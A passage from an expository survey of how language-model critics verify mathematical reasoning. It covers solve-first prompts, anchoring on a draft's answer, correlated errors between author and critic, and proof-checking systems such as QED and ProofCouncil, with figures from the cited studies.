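The larger critics gained 15 to 19 points on the drafts with wrong answers and lost 7 to 18 on those with right answers. The smallest critic lost far more than it gained. Choosing the premises was not the main difficulty for the strong models. On MATH, GPT-4o found about 90% of them, and giving it the reference premises instead raised its overall accuracy only from 76.5% to 76.8%.

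Much of the gain came from identifying accumulation errors by following the links, which requires no mathematical judgement. On GSM8K drafts with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on steps with these errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9%, while its accuracy on steps that contained a mistake of their own rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

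A smaller set of premises is not always better. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both extremes in *Graph of Verification*. They first built triangles of sums, where each number is the sum of the two neighbouring numbers above it, and changed a single digit in half of the triangles. A triangle that starts from eight numbers contains 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B had a combined score of 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it received each addition separately. When it checked whole triangles, its replies seemed to go through every equation as instructed, but its verdicts were often wrong.

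Fang and colleagues instead gave the critic one paragraph of a written *ProcessBench* solution at a time, along with all the earlier paragraphs that had passed. With Qwen2.5-72B, this scored 75.2 on MATH problems, compared with 66.5 for premise-augmented chains and 60.7 for checking the whole draft. They attribute this to the difficulty of picking out premises from ordinary prose without error, and to a missing premise doing more harm than a few irrelevant sentences. The figures for premise-augmented chains came from a public reply by that method's developers, not from a side-by-side run, and the paragraph method also checked larger units. Even so, the result suggests that the benefit of a minimal context depends on how clearly the draft shows what each step relies on.

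Two systems control how the critic may use the context instead of removing it. The prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) separates established results, which the critic may use freely, from surrounding statements that supply definitions but may be false. *Theoria* (2026) gives the critic the full proof and asks, for each step, whether the stated justification permits every change from one line to the next. This would catch an unstated assumption, but the critic can see the author's result throughout. *ODSA* (2026) hides the working and shows only the final answer, which the critic must try to refute before solving the problem itself. This prevents a persuasive argument from swaying the critic, but seeing the answer can still influence it.

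### A step verifier for physics calculations

In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe a system that combines a restricted context with an attempt to re-derive the step. They built it for long calculations in theoretical physics and used it to obtain new results in string theory. A main model organises the work and records it in a ledger, a permanent list of entries such as assumptions, derivations and results. Each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on.

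When the main model wants a step checked, a separate model receives that entry, the full text of its declared dependencies and nothing else. It works as follows:

1. It restates the claim in its own words.
2. It examines whether the dependencies support the claim.
3. It tries to derive the result by a different route, or tests it on special and extreme cases, using its own software for algebra and numerical work.
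4. It accepts or rejects the entry and gives its reasons, with a counterexample if it has found one.

After a rejection, the main model must add a correction and redo everything that relied on the faulty entry.

Whoever writes the calculation declares the dependencies, so they do not have to be inferred afterwards, as they do in SelfCheck and premise-augmented chains. If the writer forgets one, the verifier may reject a sound step or fill the gap without saying so. The verifier can also see the claimed result, because the entry contains it. Taking a different route and using separate software should make the verifier less likely to copy that result. For example, if the verifier has a program expand a product, the output does not depend on the number in the draft, provided that the verifier entered the right product.

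The larger weakness is in how the system chooses steps to check. The main model requests a step check only for entries it treats as pivotal, so a slip in a line it treats as routine, such as halving 6 while completing the square, may never reach the step verifier. A second verifier reads the whole ledger before the system releases an answer. It checks that the assumptions are recorded, that the cited entries support each step and that no step is missing, but it recalculates only key quantities, as spot checks. Morgensztern and colleagues say that the system has been more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces at catching errors in the researcher's prompts and at not claiming results it doesn't have. They give no figure for this, and they stress that the system's acceptance of a step doesn't guarantee that the step is true.

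## Solving the whole problem before judging the draft

A critic that re-solves the problem starts from the problem statement and must itself work out what to calculate. It can therefore catch errors that a critic redoing single steps can't, such as calculating the wrong thing, misreading the problem or leaving out a case. But it must be able to solve the whole problem and then compare two solutions that may have little in common.

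### The solve-first prompt

The advice to have a model work out its own solution first became widely known through OpenAI's guide to writing prompts and a 2023 course by OpenAI and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Both use the example of a student who has to find the first-year cost of a solar installation covering x square feet. Land costs $100 per square foot and panels cost $250. Maintenance costs $10 per square foot plus a flat $100,000. The correct total is

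100x + 250x + 10x + 100,000 = 360x + 100,000.

The student writes 100x for maintenance instead of 10x and gets 450x + 100,000. The student's addition is right, so a critic has to go back to the problem to find the mistake. When the course's prompt asks only whether the solution is correct, the model accepts it. The improved prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself and compare the two solutions before deciding. The model then gets 360x + 100,000 and rejects the student's answer.

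The model can see the student's solution during this check, but OpenAI's guide also describes a two-call version in which the first call leaves out that solution so that it cannot bias the model.

The comparison can also fail. In an anecdotal report, users on the course's forum said that a model had calculated 360x + 100,000 but still described the two totals as the same.

### An early test on ten questions

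*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a small test of the solve-first prompt. When GPT-4 judged other chatbots' answers, wrong answers sometimes misled it on problems it could solve when asked separately. The test used ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, for a total of 20 judgements. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

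| Prompt | What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Judged the answers directly | 14 of 20 |
| Reasoning first | Solved the question with the answers in view, then judged | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Solved the question in a separate call, then judged with its own solution as a reference | 3 of 20 |

Solving first with the answers in view removed eight failures, and hiding the answers removed three more. The first difference is large even for such a small test, but the second could easily be due to chance. The test is therefore good evidence for solving first but only weak evidence for hiding the answers.

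### When the critic cannot solve the problem

A reference written by the critic is only as good as the critic's own mathematics. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by testing 11 models as critics on 21 sets of questions, including GSM8K and MMLU Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Each critic judged whether answers from three other models were correct.

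With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the critics accepted too many answers. On MMLU Pro, the share they judged correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Knowing how to solve a question often didn't help them judge an answer to it. When Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 had solved a question that the other model got wrong, their accuracy at judging the wrong answer was still only about 60%.

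A critic that accepts too much will look best on easy questions, where it can find the answer itself and the answer it judges is usually right too. This could make solving and judging seem more closely linked than they are. Lin and colleagues therefore recorded three facts about each question: whether the critic solved it (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the answer under examination was right (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which removes the influence of A:

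r(G, J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)).

Here r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and the other two terms are defined likewise. A value near 0 means that solving a question is a poor predictor of whether the critic will judge an answer to it correctly.

Across 11 critics and three representative sets of questions, 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues then had each critic answer the question without seeing the other model's answer, and added the critic's answer to the judging prompt as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. On MMLU Pro, their range rose from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59.

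A higher correlation also means that a critic is more likely to give a wrong verdict when its own answer is wrong, so it does not necessarily mean better judging. On MMLU Pro, the self-made reference improved judging only for critics that could answer more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other question sets.

A simple calculation shows why the critic's ability to solve the problems must pass a threshold. Suppose that 60% of drafts are right and that the critic accepts a draft only if it matches the critic's own answer. When the draft is wrong, suppose the critic reaches the same wrong answer 5% of the time. If the critic solves a share s of the problems whose drafts are right, the share of its verdicts that are correct is 0.6s + 0.4 × 0.95. This is 92% if s is 0.9, 68% if s is 0.5 and 56% if s is 0.3. The last figure is below the 60% that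 a critic would get by accepting every draft. At the two lower values of s, nearly all the wrong verdicts are false alarms, since a critic that solves only half of the problems with correct drafts rejects half of those drafts.

A critic can depart from its own answer. In the prompt that Lin and colleagues used, the critic solves the question again, given both the reference and the other answer, and can choose either. It can therefore recover from a bad reference or abandon a good one. *No Free Labels* (2025) likewise reports that a model's agreement with expert judges depends on whether it can answer the question and whether its reference is correct.

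### Degrees of blindness

Prompts that tell a model to solve the problem independently differ in how much of the draft they reveal. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system where language models bid for the right to work on a problem. One of its prompts, "Blind Re-Derive", hides the draft's working and tells the critic to solve the problem from scratch. However, it gives the critic the claimed final answer first, even though the prompt is labeled as breaking the "reading anchor".

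| What the critic sees while solving | Example | What could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole draft | The solar-panel prompt | The draft's working and its answer |
| The final answer only | "Blind Re-Derive" | The answer, which the critic may work toward |
| Nothing until it has committed to an answer | The self-made reference of Lin and colleagues | Nothing while it solves, but it may give up its answer during the comparison |

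A critic that sees only the final answer, and none of the student's working, can still reconstruct the student's mistake. In the solar example, it can subtract the 350x for land and panels from the claimed total of 450x + 100,000 and conclude that maintenance must cost $100 per square foot.

Gemp and colleagues report that their auction system solved 74.8% of a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 69.2% for a single attempt. The improvement reflects the whole system, which has two other checking prompts and can revise its solutions, so it doesn't show how much this prompt contributed.

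Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, tested whether it matters if a model sees someone else's answer before or after giving its own. Claude Opus 5 had to research 53 factual questions online. In one condition, the prompt included a plausible wrong answer from the start, presented as another AI agent's conclusion. In another, the model committed to its own answer, then saw the same wrong answer and gave a final reply. Each condition had just over 200 trials.

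| Condition | Final answer was the suggested wrong one: search only | Final answer was the suggested wrong one: all tools | Final answer was correct: search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Wrong answer shown first | 54.2% | 4.2% | 34.0% |
| Wrong answer shown after the model had committed | 31.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% |

When the model could only search, it adopted the wrong answer much less often if it had already committed to its own answer. When it could also open web pages and run code, it rarely adopted the wrong answer, whether or not it had committed to its own first.

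The result is exploratory because one of the experiment's safeguards failed. Liu had told the model how many tool calls it could make, and the registered plan required overruns to stay below 5% in every condition. Overruns exceeded that level in eight of nine conditions and averaged 15.5%. Under the plan, Liu should not have run the statistical tests after this failure, but the software had already calculated them. The overruns don't obviously explain the difference, since they were slightly more common when the wrong answer came first (18.9%, compared with 14.4%). The two prompts also differed in length and wording, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. The experiment covered only one model and no mathematics.

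With search only, the wrong suggestion did not lower the share of correct answers. The model mostly adopted it where it would otherwise have given a different wrong answer or none. This matters little to someone who only wants the right answer, but a critic that adopts the draft's wrong answer fails to catch the error. The suggestion also raised the model's average confidence from 45.5 to 69.2 out of 100.

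Even when the model committed to an answer first, its final reply matched the wrong suggestion in nearly a third of trials. Without a suggestion, it never gave that wrong answer in 209 trials. A check should therefore produce far fewer false agreements if it compares the draft with the answer the model committed to and ignores any later revision. A program can make that comparison when the answers are numbers or simple formulas.

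### Finding the error with a correct solution in hand

If the two answers differ, the critic still has to find where the draft went wrong. Some experiments give the critic a reference solution, so it doesn't have to solve the problem and mainly has to compare the draft with that solution.

In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school problems, which GPT-3.5 had written to imitate students' work, and had teachers mark the first wrong step in each. The researchers added correct solutions and scored critics with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly reported cases.

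| Critic | Is the solution correct? No reference | Is the solution correct? With reference | Which step is wrong? No reference | Which step is wrong? With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

When given a reference, GPT-3.5 could almost always tell whether a solution was correct, probably because it only had to compare the final answers. It was much less reliable at finding the faulty step. The correct solutions were rewordings of the dataset's own solutions, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise.

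*LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports a larger test of locating errors, using the same 1,002 flawed solutions and another 2,077 to competition problems from PRM800K. The experimenters gave the critic either no reference, the dataset's reference solution, or a corrected version of the student's solution. The critic wrote the corrected version beforehand using the reference solution, keeping the student's method and changing only what was wrong.

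| First error located | Grade school: none | Grade school: reference | Grade school: corrected version | Competition: none | Competition: reference | Competition: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
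| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Even with a correct solution to compare against, the best critics missed over a third of the first errors in the grade-school problems and about half of those in the competition problems. A corrected version of the student's solution generally helped more than the reference solution, especially on the competition problems. Reference solutions often use different steps and variables from the student's, so the critic first has to work out which parts correspond.

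The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which solves the problems well but got worse when it used a corrected version. A manual check found that only 69.6% of its corrections were right, while most of the other models corrected over 93% of the solutions accurately. In one example, it left the student's first mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the reference's final answer, although it could solve the step correctly when given the problem on its own. This failure resembles anchoring to both the student's solution and the reference at once.

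Across the models, whether a critic had solved a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the error. But in two of the three conditions, the critic had already received a correct solution, so it had less need of its own. The weak relationship therefore doesn't mean that solving is useless to a critic that has no reference solution.

Daheim and colleagues also tried to match the steps with an algorithm. A separate model turns each step into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings have similar lists. The program compares every step of the draft with every step of the reference and gives each pair a similarity score. It then looks for the best overall matching that keeps both solutions in order. If F(i, j) is the best score for matching the first i reference steps with the first j draft steps, and s is the similarity of the last two, then

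F(i, j) = F(i − 1, j − 1) + s if s is at least a threshold t.

Otherwise the program takes the largest of three values: F(i − 1, j − 1) + s − 1, for accepting a poor match with a penalty, and F(i − 1, j) + c and F(i, j − 1) + c, for leaving one step unmatched with a small penalty, c. An unmatched reference step suggests the draft left something out, and an unmatched draft step is an addition.

On 30 pairs of solutions that people had matched by hand, the best version of the algorithm was right for 61.4% of the draft's steps. Matching steps by their numerical results was right for 51.9%, and random similarity scores for 43.6%. The algorithm leaves the checking to another method. "5 × 11 = 55" and "5 × 11 = 50" are almost identical as text, so the algorithm may well match them without detecting the error.

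### Correct solutions that take another route

Comparing a draft with a reference can also cause false alarms when the draft is correct but uses a different method. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem they call conformity bias, in which critics do worse on unusual solutions than on standard ones.

In one word problem, each of 11 gusts blows a leaf 5 feet forward, and after each gust the leaf swirls 2 feet back. The standard solution subtracts the 22 feet back from the 55 feet forward to get 33. Another solution could multiply the net gain of 3 feet per gust by 11. Both are right, but they share only the result 33. A critic that checks for 55 and 22 may flag the second solution as missing two steps.

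Li and colleagues took 200 GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o write alternative solutions by rearranging the formula behind each standard solution. A graduate student selected the best alternative for each problem. The team then made four flawed versions of every solution, which gave 2,000 drafts including the correct ones. The critic had to name both the wrong step and the type of error, or recognise that the draft was correct.

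| Critic | Standard: no reference | Alternative: no reference | Standard: matching reference | Alternative: matching reference | Alternative: standard solution as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 43.4% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2% | 55.6% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 48.8% |
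| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 38.8% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 43.5% |

Without a reference, these critics scored 7 to 10 points lower on the alternative solutions than on the standard ones. A reference that used the same method as the solution being checked nearly closed the gap. When the reference was always the standard solution, the gap widened to between 16 and 29 points, but accuracy on the alternative solutions was still 5 to 12 points higher than with no reference.

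These figures combine sound and flawed drafts, so they are not false-alarm rates. Four fifths of the drafts were flawed, and a mismatched reference could help critics catch errors while also making them reject more sound drafts. The matching reference made the task unrealistically easy because each flawed draft was an altered copy of its reference, so the critic only had to find the difference.

Ask-Before-Detection, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has the critic build a reference that follows the draft's own route:

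1. It separates the facts in the problem from the question.
2. It turns the conclusion of each draft step into a question, and adds the problem's own question at the end.
3. It answers these questions from the facts and assembles the answers into a reference solution.
4. It checks the draft against this reference.

This combines re-solving with regenerating single steps. The critic follows the draft's plan but calculates its own results. The final question can expose a draft that calculated the wrong thing. A badly worded question in the second stage could still reveal a result.

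With a self-made reference, accuracy on the alternative solutions rose to 58.0% for GPT-4o and 72.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without a reference gave 59.3%, 58.1% and 50.6%, respectively. The reference therefore helped Gemini much more than step-by-step reasoning did, but helped the other two models less.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

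The main objection to re-solving is that it tests the answer, not the reasoning. One flawed version of the leaf problem omits the step that gives 55, but still subtracts 22 from 55 and gets the correct answer. A critic that compares only final answers will accept it. Drafts with flawed reasoning and a correct answer are common among the olympiad-level problems in *ProcessBench*.

Correct answers with faulty reasoning can be even more common. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a small model write 16 solutions to each of a set of hard geometry problems, most of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. They then selected one solution with the right numerical answer for each of 195 problems. GPT-5.4 checked whether the stated facts supported the reasoning, without knowing whether the answer was right. It judged 12 of the solutions to be supported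 and 181 to be faulty, and was uncertain about two. A critic that solved these problems correctly and compared only the answers would have accepted all 195.

This is an extreme case, since the model writing the solutions was weak, the problems were hard, and 16 attempts give many chances to reach the right number by luck or bad reasoning. GPT-5.4 may also have rejected some sound solutions. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed, and people agreed with all 20 they reviewed, but Yue and Qu note that these checks don't establish how accurate GPT-5.4 was on the full set.

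How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the check. An engineer who only needs the cost of a solar installation can accept the right total from faulty working, although the same working may give a wrong total when prices change. A teacher or referee needs to know whether the reasoning is sound. Re-solving still helps them reject drafts, but when the answers agree, they also need to check the steps.

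A critic has even less to compare when the draft is a proof, because the problem statement already gives the conclusion. If the critic finds its own proof, it has confirmed that the theorem is true, but it still has to read the draft's argument to find out whether that argument proves the theorem.

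## When a second derivation is not independent

A second derivation can expose a mistake in the draft only if it does not repeat that mistake. Two derivations are independent if an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely. Hiding the draft from the critic keeps it from copying the draft's mistakes, but the author and critic may still share a misconception or go wrong at the same difficult step.

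### A small model of misses and false alarms

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It needs three probabilities:

- **a_w** is the chance that the critic derives the right result for a step that the draft got wrong.
- **s** is the chance that, when the critic also gets such a step wrong, it arrives at the draft's value and not at some other wrong value.
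- **a_r** is the chance that the critic derives the right result for a step that the draft got right.

If the comparison is perfect, the critic flags a step exactly when its own value differs from the draft's. It then misses a wrong step only if it makes a mistake and gets the same value as the draft, which has probability (1 − a_w)s. It raises a false alarm whenever it gets a correct step wrong, which has probability 1 − a_r.

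Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong, a_w is 0.7, s is 0.5 and a_r is 0.97. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong. The critic misses 15% of these, or 7.5, and catches 42.5. It also rejects 3% of the 950 correct steps, which gives 28.5 false alarms, so about 60% of its 71 flags are right. The false alarms are this common because there are 19 times as many correct steps as wrong ones, even though the critic is much more reliable on the correct steps.

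A flag can also mark a real error when the critic's own value is wrong. Of the 42.5 errors caught, the critic has the correct value for 35 and a different wrong value for 7.5. If a program replaced the draft's value with the critic's at every flag, it would correct 35 steps but introduce errors into 28.5 that had been right, so the number of wrong steps would fall only from 50 to 43.5. After a mismatch, it is therefore better to recheck the step than to adopt the critic's value.

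### Trading false alarms for misses

Now suppose the same critic has the draft's result in its prompt, and anchoring lowers a_w to 0.4 and raises s to 0.9. The miss rate becomes 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, and 27 of the 50 wrong steps pass. The blind critic reproduced the draft's wrong value 15% of the time, so anchoring raises the miss rate by 39 percentage points.

Seeing the draft can also help, because a correct result in the prompt may keep the critic from making a mistake. To reflect this, the last column below uses an assumed a_r of 0.995 instead of 0.97.

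| Per 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong | Blind | Draft in view, a_r unchanged | Draft in view, a_r raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps caught | 42.5 | 23 | 23 |
| Wrong steps missed | 7.5 | 27 | 27 |
| False alarms | 28.5 | 28.5 | 4.75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 45% | 83% |
| Share of accepted steps that are wrong | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In the last column, the anchored critic raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Someone who looks only at the objections would prefer it, because 83% of its objections are justified. The blind critic would suit someone who relies on the accepted steps, because the steps it accepts contain less than a third as many errors.

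When Jiang and colleagues tested PedCoT, GPT-4 also missed more errors with the step in view. But its false alarms rose too on the competition problems, so a higher a_r is possible but not guaranteed. Cheng and colleagues found that models did worse at solving problems with a wrong draft in view, which also points to a lower a_w.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar but broader pattern. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at judging a candidate solution than at solving the same task. This is striking because guessing "correct" or "incorrect" is right about half the time on a balanced test, while guessing the solution to an open question is almost always wrong. However, a low judging score could come from false alarms as well as misses, so it doesn't directly measure a_w.

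### Hard steps are hard for both

Even without anchoring, a_w will usually be lower than a_r, because the steps a draft gets wrong tend to be difficult. As another invented example, suppose a model always gets 900 of 1,000 steps right. It gets each of the other 100 wrong half the time, with the same wrong value each time. Its overall error rate is 5%.

The model now derives every step twice, in separate runs with no access to each other. All the mistakes fall on the 100 hard steps, and both runs are wrong on a quarter of those, or 25 steps. That is ten times as many as if the runs were independent, when both would be wrong on 5% of 5% of all the steps, or 2.5 steps. The second run therefore misses half of the first run's mistakes, even though it is 95% accurate overall and can't see the first run's work.

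In the model, a_w is 0.5 and s is 1. The second run also gets about 97% of the first run's correct steps right, so a_r is high, at about 0.97. A critic's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how many errors it will catch in a particular author's drafts.

How mistakes arise affects s. In the additions that Bertolazzi and colleagues used, a wrong total could be any of nine numbers, so if random slips were spread evenly, two would coincide only one time in nine. But many mistakes follow a pattern. Anyone who halves 6 twice while completing the square gets 3/2, and anyone who takes "pennies" to mean money converts the quarters. Running the same critic more times will expose its occasional slips, but not a misreading that it repeats every time.

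### Models that solve alike

If shared mistakes matter, a critic should do better on drafts by a model unlike itself. A 2025 experiment tested this on nine problem sets, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems included grade-school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, and general and scientific knowledge questions. The critic received a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict on the whole solution.

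The experimenters compared three pairings: a model checking its own solutions, a model checking solutions from its own family (such as another size of Qwen3), and a model checking solutions from a different family. They measured the benefit of a critic by its "verifier gain", which estimates how much more accurate a solver becomes if it keeps trying until the critic accepts a solution. If the solver is right with probability a, and the critic accepts a share T of right solutions and a share F of wrong ones, the gain is

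aT / (aT + (1 − a)F) − a.

The gain from using a critic is the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 60% of the time and the critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the gain is 0.54/0.66 − 0.60, or about 22 percentage points. If the critic accepted 60% of wrong solutions instead, the gain would fall to about 9 points.

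Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from a critic in the same family and most from one in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong solutions, but slightly fewer of other families' wrong solutions. When solvers could retry up to nine times, the actual improvements broadly followed the predicted gains.

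They also measured similarity directly, using the three smallest models from each of four families, which gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. For each pair, they converted both models' solutions into lists of numbers representing their content and calculated how alike the lists were. The more alike the solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong solutions the critic accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, while within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

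A second measure of similarity was how predictable the solver's text was to the critic. Critics again accepted more errors when the text was more predictable, with slopes of 0.24 within families and 0.46 across them. The slope for the gain was 0.04 within families and −0.18 across them.

These results fit the idea of shared errors, but they don't measure s. The critic could see the solution, so it may have accepted a wrong one because it would have made the same mistake, or because the solution was written in a familiar way, and two models can write alike yet make different mistakes. The family labels are also imperfect. The DeepSeek models in the test are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the cross-family pairs share an ancestor. This probably makes the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs look smaller than it is.

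After Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models were trained into reasoning models, they solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking themselves. They also became better at checking solutions from other model families, with Qwen3 improving most.

The experimenters suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. That could make a second check less useful, because the mistakes left in the finished solution are the ones the first check missed, and the same model is likely to miss many of them again.

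### A weaker critic with different mistakes

A checker that makes different mistakes from the solver might be useful even if it is worse at mathematics. Miao and colleagues tested this with SelfCheck, which hides the original step while the checker regenerates it. GPT-4 wrote two solutions per question for 500 questions from each dataset, and either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. The checker's scores weighted a vote between the two answers.

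| Final answers right, solutions by GPT-4 | No check | GPT-4 checks | GPT-3.5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| MathQA (middle school) | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| MATH (competition) | 47.9% | 51.3% | 48.9% |

GPT-3.5 was a better critic than GPT-4 on the two easier datasets, by about six questions on GSM8K and one or two on MathQA. Miao and colleagues think this is probably because using a different model made the critic's mistakes less correlated with those of the model that wrote the solution. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is slight, because GPT-3.5's leads are small and GPT-4 led by twelve questions on the competition problems in MATH.

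The published percentages imply that when exactly one of GPT-4's two solutions was right, GPT-3.5 picked it about 62% of the time on GSM8K, 76% on MathQA and 55% on MATH. GPT-3.5 therefore did only slightly better than chance on MATH, which consists of competition problems.

In the model above, a weaker critic can miss fewer errors and still be less useful. Suppose its a_w is 0.6 instead of 0.7, but its s is 0.2 instead of 0.5 because it makes different mistakes. Its miss rate is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, about half that of the stronger critic. But if its a_r is also lower, at 0.90 instead of 0.97, the weaker critic raises 95 false alarms per 1,000 steps instead of 28.5, and only about a third of its flags are right. On easy problems a weaker model can still do nearly every step, so a_r stays high and making different mistakes is an advantage. On hard problems the false alarms may outweigh that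 advantage.

### Proofs without a value to compare

The model above applies only when each step has a value to compare, but the conclusion of a proof step is often stated in advance. Agreement between author and critic then means only that both found the same argument convincing.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) present an open-source system that uses language models to plan, write and verify proofs of open research problems. They found that when a model wrote and verified a proof in the same session, it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. They call this context contamination because the verifying model has the whole history of the attempt in its prompt.

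An and colleagues also report that in their earliest attempts they used the same model to write and verify proofs, but in separate calls. This kept the history out of the verifier's prompt, yet the verifier often missed subtle flaws and accepted too many bad proofs, though they give no counts. They attribute this to a bias that remains across separate calls because the author and verifier share the same reasoning tendencies. The verifier also had to see the finished proof, so the proof itself could have swayed it.

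In the published system, the verifier receives the original problem and the finished proof, but not the author's working or earlier attempts. It restates each assertion, lists what the assertion depends on and checks the inference and any calculations. Users can also have one company's model write a proof and another company's model verify it.

QED's results show that a model can sometimes check its own proofs well. In one part of the evaluation, GPT-5.5 both wrote and verified 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects. It accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields upheld all of them. Even if the 17 were independent cases, this result would be compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong, and several probably concern related problems, which would weaken the evidence further. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, but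 if most of them were wrong, the verifier missed few errors.

It isn't clear what caused the improvement over the early attempts. An and colleagues removed several other parts of the system, such as the required citation format and the separate planning stage, to see what each contributed. They did this for only two probability problems, and they did not test putting the author and verifier back in the same session.

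### A critic with a history

A critic can also lose its independence by reading many versions of the same proof. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems and expert referees. GPT-5.5-Pro served as both author and critic. The author revised its proof in response to the critic's comments, and the critic normally kept the earlier versions and its own comments in its prompt.

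To limit the influence of this history, the system started a new critic every three rounds. Whenever the critic with a history accepted a proof, a fresh critic also had to accept it before the system returned it as a solution.

On the tenth problem, the critic with a history accepted the proof at seven iterations, and the fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees later found that the proof made partial progress but needed major revision, so the fresh critic was right to reject it.

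Both critics were the same model, so a difference in mathematical ability cannot explain this case. The critic with a history may have become used to the author's approach, or it may have mainly checked whether the latest version answered its previous objections. A fresh critic would have to examine the entire argument. Luck seems less likely. If a fresh critic had an even chance of accepting each version, it would reject seven in a row only once in 128 times. But the versions probably shared the same gap, so they were not seven separate tests.

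Schmitt and colleagues report two cases where the critic started afresh but still reached the wrong verdict. On the eighth problem, it accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not support. On the third problem, it rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees considered the final version correct apart from minor revisions.

They then examined the accepted error on the eighth problem. Given only the submitted proof, GPT-5.5-Pro partly identified the weak point but asked for minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it asked for major revisions and recognised that a substantial part was missing. After seeing the referees' reports as well, it agreed with high confidence that the central assertion remained unproved. The human solution may have given the model a comparison it could not produce itself. But a model may also change its verdict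 because an authority disagrees with it, so its agreement with the referees is weak evidence that it understood the flaw.

QED and ProofCouncil each report observations from a single system. Neither compared critics with and without a review history on a fixed set of flawed proofs, so the reports support using a fresh critic but don't show how many errors it would catch in general. A fresh critic has no record of earlier reviews, but it isn't blind to the author's reasoning, because it reads the full argument and, in ProofCouncil, also receives the author's research notes.

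### What re-deriving a proof step can mean

A model checking a proof can re-derive a step by trying to prove the claim from the same premises, without seeing the author's argument. If it finds a proof, the claim follows, and if it finds a counterexample, the draft is wrong. Finding neither shows little, because the step may be too hard for the model. A model that rejected every step it could not prove would raise many false alarms on difficult mathematics.

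Re-deriving can also mean testing the claim on special cases. A single failure refutes a general claim, but successes prove it only if the cases cover every possibility.

One example is a fact that ProofCouncil uses in one of its proofs: if you take n different whole numbers and subtract them from one another in every possible way, you get at least 2n − 1 different results, counting zero and negative numbers. For instance, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 give −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 results.

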